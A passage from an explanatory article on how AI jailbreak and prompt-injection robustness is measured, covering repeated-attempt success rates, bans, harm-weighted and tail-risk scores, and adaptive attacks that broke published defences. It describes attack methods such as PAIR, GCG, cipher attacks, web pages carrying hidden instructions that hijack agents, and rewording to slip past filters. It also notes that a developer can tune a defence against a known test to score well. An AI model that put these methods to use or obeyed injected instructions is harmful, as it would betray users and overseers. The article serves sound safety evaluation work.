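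SABER's remaining errors are more often underestimates than overestimates, which is the worse direction for a safety test. Its fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, target, judge and list of goals. The prediction also assumes that attempts are independent, so it may be too low for an attacker who learns from each failure.

Another problem is that the judge's false positives accumulate with repeated attempts. SABER would not detect them, because its data and the "true" figure it is meant to predict come from the same judge. In the experiment, switching judges changed ASR@1000 by up to 10 points.

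### Rankings that reverse

The attack that succeeds most often on one attempt may not be the one that succeeds most often within 100. Feng and colleagues compared random letter changes with an attack in which a trained model writes text to append to the request. They tested both against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. For a single attempt, the fitted distributions imply average success rates of roughly 27% for the trained model and 15% for the letter changes. By 15 attempts the letter changes had overtaken the trained model, and at 1,000 they reached 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

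The values of $a$ explain the reversal. For the trained model, $a$ was 0.16, so it had a high chance of success on some goals and almost none on many others. For the letter changes, $a$ was 0.37, so there were fewer goals with almost no chance of success. A researcher who compares attacks at $k = 1$ might therefore discard the one that an attacker who can make many attempts should prefer. The previous section's comparison between one response and the best of 392 had a related flaw, since it used a different $k$ for each attack.

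### At least once or every time

ASR@100 gives the same credit to a jailbreak that worked once in 100 attempts and to one that worked every time. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that a lucky success should count less than one an attacker can repeat. They propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if all $k$ evaluations of it give a harmful result. For a goal with success probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed is $p^k$, while the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$.

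As $k$ grows, "at least once" rises toward the share of goals that have any chance of success, and "every time" falls toward the share that are certain to succeed. For the even assistant, the chance of ten successes in a row is $0.01^{10}$, which is practically zero. The lopsided assistant scores 1% on both measures at any $k$.

Monteuuis and colleagues tried four attacks on five open models, with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard classifier as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations they compared. For example, the ASR of PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's responses, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

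However, when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it gave the same response the same verdict every time, the drop disappeared. It had come from randomness in the judge. The experiment is therefore better evidence of unstable verdicts than of unstable jailbreaks. Requiring ten identical verdicts removes many false positives, but it also removes real successes that a noisy judge misses once.

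The more useful measure depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one set of instructions and can recognise a good answer needs the attack to work only once. For someone who sells a jailbreak to others, or who can't check whether it worked, success on every attempt is closer to what matters.

### What developers publish

Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often with repeated attempts, according to figures from late 2025. The success rate was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at 100. The figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported, though VentureBeat wrongly presented them as results for coding. Anthropic's system card, the report on safety tests published with the model, describes the benchmark as a test of tool use, built from attacks that had already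 worked against several models.

The card's own coding results are much lower. Anthropic measured them with an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adjusts its prompt injections over up to 200 attempts. The table compares several published figures with the upper limit $1-(1-m)^k$, the success rate that independent attempts would reach if all goals were equally easy. The coding and computer-use figures are for models without additional safeguards. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

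| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If all goals were equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 63.0% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% (200) | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% (200) | 75% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, standard | 0.71% | 28.6% (200) | 76% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% (200) | nearly 100% |
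| Opus 4.6, computer use, extended thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) | nearly 100% |

Every measured rate is well below the limit, even though an attacker who learns from earlier attempts could in principle exceed it. The rates are probably lower because some goals are much harder than others. A buyer who saw only the 0.3% for Opus 4.5 and applied the simple formula would expect 45% after 200 attempts, more than four times the measured rate. Assuming the rate stays at 0.3% however many attempts are made would underestimate the measured rate by a factor of more than 30.

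The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of the model's February 2026 system card. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had scored 0% on computer use even after 200 attempts, and Anthropic responded by promising to develop stronger attacks. The higher computer-use scores for Opus 4.6 may therefore reflect stronger attacks rather than a less robust model. In coding, Opus 4.6 scored 0% over 200 attempts.

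The computer-use test also seems to have only 14 goals, since all its published 200-attempt rates are multiples of one fourteenth. A single goal would therefore change the score by about 7 points. For Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, safeguards lowered the single-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the 200-attempt rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The rise probably means that attacks achieved one more goal, which is too small a difference to conclude that the safeguards did harm. But there is also no sign that they would stop a persistent attacker.

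The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5 on another Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is a 2026 model, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. If the attempts were independent, the limits given earlier put the single-attempt rate between 0.13% and 2.0%. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

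Other developers' figures are harder to put on the same scale. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 model, refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 91.5% describes single attempts and every response other than a refusal is a success for the attacker, Astra's single-attempt success rate is 8.5%. After ten independent attempts per request, the rate could still be 8.5% if the same requests succeed each time, or as high as 59% if all requests are equally likely to succeed. VentureBeat gives single-attempt rates of 12.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the benchmark where Opus 4.5 had 4.7%. The Decoder reports rates of up to 92% for such rivals.

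### Measuring effort instead of attempts

Counting attempts treats them all as if they took the same amount of computation. One step of GCG, the attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a request, tests 128 candidate strings on the target model, while a template attack just wraps the request in ready-made text. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the number of attempts with the amount of computation. The idea comes from classical security, where the effort needed to break a system is called its "work factor".

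A risk-compute curve shows the share of goals achieved so far against the average number of arithmetic operations used per goal. The count includes running the target model, the judge and any model that helps the attacker. A convenient summary is the amount of computation at which the curve reaches 50%. If the curve doesn't reach 50% within the limit of ten steps, this amount is recorded as infinite.

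One of their targets was a version of the open model Tulu 3 without safety training. All three attacks they tried reached an ASR of 100% within ten steps. But to reach 50%, the template attack needed about 9 trillion operations per goal, while PAIR needed 11 trillion and GCG 59 trillion.

The curves of two systems can also cross. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the open model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. Under the PAIR attack, the original resisted better when the attacker had little computation, and the safety-trained version resisted better when the attacker had more, so a test at one fixed budget would have missed the reversal. Under the GCG attack, the extra training made the model more vulnerable at every budget, raising the attack success rate after ten steps from 36% to 67%.

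Computation is an imperfect measure of effort, though. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with half a billion. Much of that increase comes from the larger model's size, since it has about 15 times as many parameters and each step of the attack therefore takes more computation. The larger model was also harder to attack, as GCG's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. An attacker who uses a company's chatbot doesn't pay for that computation directly. The measure also leaves out the attacker's own time and the risk of getting caught, which may matter more.

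The attacks in these experiments also took little computation in absolute terms. Ten steps of GCG against 200 goals took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per goal. These were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the best-defended commercial systems may take far more computation to attack. But for open models of this size, the computation required is very unlikely to deter anyone.

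### Attackers who cannot keep trying

A developer might object that hardly anyone gets 200 attempts, because companies watch for abuse and ban accounts, and attackers run out of time and money. Ehghaghi and colleagues similarly argue that a vulnerability matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than it is worth. OpenAI describes layers of defence that a test of the model alone would miss, including detection of abuse after the fact and stricter treatment of accounts it considers higher risk. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk. If $p$ falls after every suspicious request, a formula that holds it constant will overstate the attacker's chances.

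A simple model shows how much bans could matter. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and that each failure leads to a ban with probability $q$. The attacker continues until one or the other happens. The chance of eventual success, $P$, then satisfies $P = p + (1-p)(1-q)P$, because after a failure without a ban the attacker is back where they started. Solving for $P$ gives

$$P=\frac{p}{p+q-pq}.$$

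With $p = 1\%$ and $q = 5\%$, this is about 17%. Without bans, the same attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 1,000. An attacker who never succeeds makes 20 attempts on average before being banned, and ASR@20 is about 18%, close to the exact answer. A company that knows roughly how many attempts attackers get before it stops them could therefore report the ASR for that number, whereas the figure for 200 attempts would overstate the risk.

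The calculation assumes that a ban is final. If the attacker can open ten accounts and the company doesn't connect them, the chance of success rises from 17% to 84%. An attacker can also practise unobserved by downloading an open model and attacking that copy without limit. Some of the resulting attacks carry over to other systems. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attacks on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and tried them on a different one with 8 billion. The attacks achieved 15% of the goals, after which further optimisation brought little improvement. The owner of a system attacked this way would see only a few attempts, even if the attacker had made thousands elsewhere.

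Bans are least useful against prompt injection, because an attacker who hides instructions on a public web page may not have an account with the AI company. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign, which reaches millions of users once each, with a government that tries thousands of variations on a single target. The attacker behind ASR@k resembles the government, while the one who hides instructions on a web page is more like the phisher. As Anthropic notes in its card for Opus 4.5, one such page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents each read the page once and the attack works 1% of the time, it will hijack about 1,000 of them.

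## What an average over targets and harms conceals

A prompt injection that hijacks 1,000 agents has the same attack success rate whether it makes each agent send a pointless email or empty its user's bank account, because the rate counts every achieved goal as 1. Testers also average over attack settings, subject areas, and more and less harmful answers, and each of these averages leaves out information that matters for judging the risk.

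### Goals that differ in harm

Suppose attackers try the same 100 goals against two systems. They achieve two goals against system A, each doing 1,000 units of harm, and ten against system B, each doing 1 unit. The attack success rate is five times higher for B (10% versus 2%), but the successful attacks on A do 200 times as much harm (2,000 units versus 10).

A harm-weighted score takes this into account:

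$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the harm that achieving goal $i$ would cause, and $s_i$ is 1 if the attacker achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. A scores 20 and B scores 0.1. The ASR is the same formula with every $w_i$ set to 1, so a tester who doesn't choose weights is in effect treating every goal as equally harmful.

The weights are open to dispute, but ranking A and B may not require precise ones. A is worse than B as long as each of A's two goals does more than five times the harm of each of B's ten. The score also assumes that attackers pursue all goals equally often. If they tried B's goals more than 200 times as often as A's, B would cause more harm in total.

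The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found that the success of agent hijacking, a type of indirect prompt injection, varied widely with the attacker's goal. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, CAISI tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The tests used AgentDojo, a simulation of everyday office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. In each scenario, the agent came across data containing the attacker's instructions while doing a legitimate task.

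The study looked closely at five goals:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger the user's two-factor login code
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing the user's five largest cloud files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

The average success rate was 57%, with some goals well above that and others far below. The malicious program had a high success rate and is among the most serious goals because it can enable many other attacks. The file theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that developers should still guard against it because so much user data is at stake. If the harmless email and the file theft swapped success rates, the average would still be 57%, but the user would be much worse off.

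When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose only to 80%, a sign that some goals remained hard.

### Attack settings

Most jailbreak methods have settings, such as the template for the prompt or the number of times the attacker may revise it. Researchers often publish the success rate for the best setting they tried. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting is from the average one:

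$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

It is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of goals that at least one setting achieves:

$$\text{UC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, s_i(v),$$

where $s_i(v)$ is 1 if setting $v$ achieves goal $i$.

The experiments tested two attacks on small open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, was run with nine settings. Bijection learning, which teaches the target a cipher and then sends the request in that cipher, was run with 36.

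| Attack and target | Best setting | Mean of settings | VSM | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The union, the share of goals that at least one setting achieves, exceeds the best single setting's ASR by 18 to 33 percentage points. The gap arises because different settings achieve different goals. If one setting achieved half the goals and another achieved the other half, the best ASR would be 50% and the union 100%. Against Llama, no single setting achieved more than 17 of the 100 goals, but together the settings achieved 43.

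Maple and colleagues consider the objection that the best ASR is the right figure because it shows what an attacker can do. That is true only for an attacker who uses one setting for every goal, and a real attacker can switch settings after a failure.

Some of the gap may come from the extra attempts, though. In the longest PAIR runs against Mistral, the three templates achieved 53%, 55% and 69% of the goals. If their successes were independent, at least one template would have achieved $1 - 0.47 \times 0.45 \times 0.31$, or about 93%, of the goals. The measured figure was 88%, so the successes overlapped more than they would by chance. Running the best template three times might have closed part of the gap, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

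The VSM also depends heavily on which settings the testers include. In all three bijection experiments, the best setting was one in which the "cipher" left all 26 letters unchanged. Most settings with a real cipher did badly, probably because the models were too small to follow it. If we keep only the six settings without a real cipher, the VSM for Mistral falls from 0.80 to 0.19. UC has a similar problem, since adding settings can raise it but never lower it. Both measures are therefore hard to interpret without the list of settings.

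### Domains

An average over subject areas can depend on how many requests each area contributes. For example, attackers might succeed on 10% of 90 requests about fraud and 50% of ten requests about weapons. The average success rate is then 14% if every request counts equally and 30% if both areas count equally. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that researchers state which of the two they report.

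An attack success rate averaged over targets or harms doesn't show where a system is weak. In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on ten kinds of harmful request. Two of the models had almost the same overall attack success rate.

| Model | Overall | Copyright | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero | 72% | 94% | 53% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 74% | 66% | 97% |
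| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30% | 31% | 29% |

The last column would matter a great deal to someone choosing a model for a counselling service, who would learn nothing useful from the difference between 72% and 74%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the overall rate is a fair summary of these two areas.

A high average can also hide a weakness shared across the industry. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the average safety score over ten domains was 73.2%. The six best models all averaged above 83%, but none responded safely to more than half of the tests on privacy and impersonation.

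Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, avoid the problem by never pooling results across domains. In July 2026 they tested flagship models on five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They call a jailbreak universal for a domain if it achieves at least 75% of that domain's 72 goals. A jailbreak that achieved every biological goal and nothing else would count as universal for biology, even though it would average only 20% over the five domains.

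In tests of xAI's Grok using attacks chosen by an expert, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten in Grok 4.3 to zero in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it stayed about the same or rose. A count pooled across all five domains would have obscured the clear improvement in biology.

### Degrees of harm within a success

Even for a single goal, a vague paragraph and a complete set of instructions may both pass the judge's threshold and count as successes. Averaging the judge's ratings doesn't solve this. Ten responses that each score 0.4 out of 1 have the same average as four that score 1 and six that score 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the success rate is 0% in the first case and 40% in the second.

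*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of jailbreaks under repeated sampling, grades the severity of every response that its judge accepted as a success. The lowest grade includes responses that only restate the task. These were a particular concern because some of the attacks require the model to complete a code template, which it can do without providing anything useful.

Grading successes separately for actionable help can lower the reported success rate but can't raise it. On the three models with enough data, the share of successes that gave actionable help differed by less than 4 percentage points between defended and undefended versions. The plain success rate therefore overstated the harm about equally for both versions.

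### Reporting the worst results

A limit on average harm still allows some severe failures, as Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety*. If the average may not exceed $\mu$, harm can still exceed a much higher threshold $\tau$ in a share $\alpha$ of cases, provided that $\alpha\tau < \mu$. With an average limit of 1 unit and a threshold of 10, 9% of cases could each involve 11 units of harm while the rest involved none, and the average would be 0.99.

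Their alternative, which they use when training models further, is to limit the share of bad cases directly:

$$\Pr(h > \tau) \le \alpha.$$

Limiting the share of goals whose harm exceeds a threshold does not limit how far the harm exceeds it. System A would meet a requirement that at most 5% of goals cause more than 10 units of harm, since only 2% do, even though those two goals cause 1,000 units each.

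Several other summaries describe the tail, meaning the few worst results. Let $h_{(1)} \ge h_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge h_{(n)}$ be the harms from a test in descending order, with 0 for goals that the attacker didn't achieve. Worst-$k$ reporting gives the average of the $k$ largest:

$$W_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_{(j)}.$$

A quantile, which financial analysts call value at risk, is the smallest level of harm that at least a share $q$ of the results stay within:

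$$\text{VaR}_q = \min\{h : \Pr(H \le h) \ge q\}.$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst share $1-q$ of cases. One way to compute it is

$$\text{CVaR}_q = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(H - t,\, 0)]}{1-q} \right\}.$$

For 100 equally weighted goals and $q = 0.95$, this equals $W_5$, the average of the five worst results. For system A, $W_5 = (1{,}000 + 1{,}000 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 400$.

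| Summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 2% | 10% |
| Average harm | 20 | 0.1 |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 1 |
| 99% quantile | 1,000 | 1 |
| CVaR at 95% | 400 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1,000 | 1 |

The 95% quantile ranks the systems in the wrong order because it ignores the results above it, which include the only two of A's 100 results that aren't zero. CVaR includes those results, so it is the safer choice when a few goals could account for most of the harm.

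Researchers have begun to use CVaR for language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for rewards, where the worst outcomes are the lowest instead of the highest. That paper describes CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the quantile, a common shorthand that fails when many results are tied. A's 95% quantile is 0, so under that description the average would include all 100 goals and give a CVaR of 20 instead of 400. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) applies CVaR to the toxicity of a model's responses and adjusts a filter to keep the CVaR within a limit.

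### Forecasting failures that the test is too small to show

All these summaries describe failures that occurred in the test, but a widely used system will also have failures too rare to appear in it. Extreme-value theory offers a way to forecast them. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first measure each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest values in the test to forecast the highest $p$ among many more queries.

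It converts each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is close to a straight line when the score is high. If one query in $n$ has a score above $\psi$, then

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$.

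On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose the highest $p$ is about $10^{-6}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The exponent has gone from $-6$ to $-4$, so the factor is two thirds. Applying it twice more gives $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, among 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, among 100,000. A developer who had seen no $p$ above one in ten thousand would then expect the worst of 100,000 queries to succeed about once in 60 tries.

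To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

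The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were much closer, the others must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to compute but covers only one of many possible harmful responses. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

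The forecast depends most on the assumption that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. It also assumes a straight line, but Jones and colleagues could check that assumption up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They did not test a change in the distribution, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting risk from a large population of users whose habits stay the same than from a determined attacker.

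Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated chance that the open model Phi-4 would respond harmfully from about one in a million to 19%.

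Angell and colleagues also reduced the number of samples needed to measure such small probabilities. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If half the copy's responses are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is $0.5/5{,}000$, or one in ten thousand. The method can estimate such a probability from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original would contain no harmful response about 95% of the time. It requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester of a commercial system usually couldn't use it.

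They also accurately predicted the highest risk among unseen queries. But they split one pool of reworded requests at random into test and deployment queries, so this result also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries.

### Why averages remain useful

Tail measures depend on very few observations. If one of A's two failures turned out to be a judging error, its CVaR would fall from 400 to 200, whereas one such error among B's ten failures would only lower B's ASR from 10% to 9%. Harm weights make the problem worse, since a single heavily weighted goal can determine the result. An average over many goals is more stable, and testing more goals makes it more precise.

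A maximum, or a count of exploits, also depends on how hard someone searched. Timm and colleagues first tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert then assembled 500 combinations, of which 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the first search but only 1.7 times as many in the second.

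The average success rates also rose under expert guidance, but their order hardly changed. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the rank correlation between the two searches was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Both searches drew on the same 67 techniques, so a very different kind of attack might have changed the order.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. All 13 failed at least once, so a worst-case verdict would treat them alike, but attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but not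 the other way round. This suggests the ranking reflects a real difference between the models.

Sometimes the choice of summary makes little difference. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) scored models by both the worst and the mean of three results. The worst-of-three scores were higher, but every trend stayed the same.

Testers can also leave the choice to readers by publishing the result for every goal and setting. Maple and colleagues point out that researchers have often already run the various settings to find the best one, so the main extra work is reporting the results. A hospital and a bank could then each apply their own harm weights to the same 100 goals.

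## How scores change when the attacker adapts to the defence

Even a report that gives the result for every goal covers only the attacks its testers ran. Many tests use a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the defence under test. Real attackers can see what the defence blocks and try something else. When researchers did the same to published defences, success rates often rose from near zero to above 90%.

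### Why a fixed list gives only a lower bound

Suppose the testers of the cooking assistant use the same trick for all 50 of their goals, a sentence saying that the kitchen has no utensils. The developer then adds a filter that rejects any message containing the word "utensils". On the next run the attack success rate is 0%, but an attacker who writes "cutlery" instead will succeed as often as before.

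Let $L$ be the attacks on the list, $A$ all the attacks that the threat model allows, and $s_i(a)$ equal 1 if attack $a$ achieves goal $i$ and 0 otherwise. Every attack in $L$ is also in $A$, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in L}s_i(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A}s_i(a).$$

The left side is the share of the $n$ goals that the listed attacks achieve, and the right side is the share that the best possible attacker would achieve. Judging errors aside, the static score is therefore a lower bound on the best attacker's score, and the gap can be as large as 100 percentage points.

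A developer who knows which attacks a test uses can lower the measured success rate without lowering the success rate of the strongest possible attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state as an informal theorem that, for any proposed attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer can get a perfect score even more easily by running the test's own judge inside the system and blocking every response it would classify as harmful.

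*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again with the new version. A vendor who patches a defence against the attacks that an adaptive test found, then reruns those same attacks, is running a static test, not an adaptive one.

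### The breaking of image-classifier defences

Researchers learned this first with image classifiers, where an attacker changes an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the classifier mislabels it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting such images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the developers trained it but has no copy of it.

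All ten detectors failed against attacks designed for them. Two of them caught at least 98% of attacks on images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use. When the attacker knew everything about the detectors, both failed every time, and the attacker had to change the images only about 10% more than without a detector. An attacker without a copy of the detector could train a similar one and develop attacks against that.

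A year later, Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The usual attack on a classifier computes a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, and follows it in small steps. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, so this attack failed, but slightly altered images could still fool the classifiers. Athalye and colleagues worked around this problem and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

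One of the six defences resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with an attack that accounted for all the randomness. The two defences that held up both used forms of adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier during training and teach it the correct answers, but the better one still classified only 47% of attacked images correctly.

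By 2020, nearly all developers of new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 such defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

In one case, the researchers thought the developers had done everything right and expected the defence to survive. They then noticed that the developers' attack maximised slightly the wrong quantity. Correcting this cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another. The second version was much weaker than reported but still gave some protection.

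### What standard attack suites fixed

Many of these bad evaluations came from badly tuned attacks, a problem that a standard tool can prevent. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a suite that needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

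In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. They evaluate every model themselves and allow the attacker the same changes to each image, so readers can compare the results.

Croce and colleagues had to exclude some kinds of defence to keep the scores reliable, including classifiers with random components and those whose gradient is zero. Standard attacks fail against these classifiers even when the classifiers are not robust. Testing them requires tailored attacks, which Croce and colleagues concede "can hardly be standardized".

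AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that the leaderboard accepts. One such model had a reported accuracy under attack of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and repeating one of its attacks from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning when its results show the pattern that revealed the problem with this model. Tramèr and colleagues tested four of the same defences as Croce and Hein, and completely broke two that AutoAttack had broken only partly.

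Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, which seems right. A defence that fails it is weak, but one that passes may resist only AutoAttack's four well-known attacks.

No good defence for image classifiers has survived adaptive testing. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and protects only against the kind of change used in training. Some other defences are mathematically proven to work, but typically only against changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

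### Twelve defences for language models

Language models are harder to test with adaptive attacks. Rando and colleagues explain that text changes in whole words or characters, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in small steps as with pixels. They add that people working by hand still find better attacks than programs do. Researchers have therefore tended to use lists of old jailbreaks or generic automated attacks.

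Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how much this matters. The paper appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among others. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any text from outside.
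- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that try to recognise attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a hidden test question.

The attackers used four kinds of search. The first used gradients to guide changes to the attack, as far as text allows. The second trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they worked. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model revised a pool of promising attacks. The fourth was done by people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. In every case, the attacker tried an attack, saw how well it did, and used the result to write a better one.

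Adaptive attacks achieved success rates of at least 90% against ten of the 12 defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on a static test to 96%, and attacks on Circuit Breakers succeeded for every goal. PIGuard held up best, with a 71% attack success rate. The Data Sentinel test measured whether the attacker could make the model do a different task from the one it was given, and the model did that task with over 80% accuracy.

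The next table shows the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is a single template included with the AgentDojo test environment. The evolutionary search had up to 800 attempts per scenario, and the median covers only the scenarios where it succeeded. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Static attack | Evolutionary search | Median attempts to succeed | Ordinary tasks |
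|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
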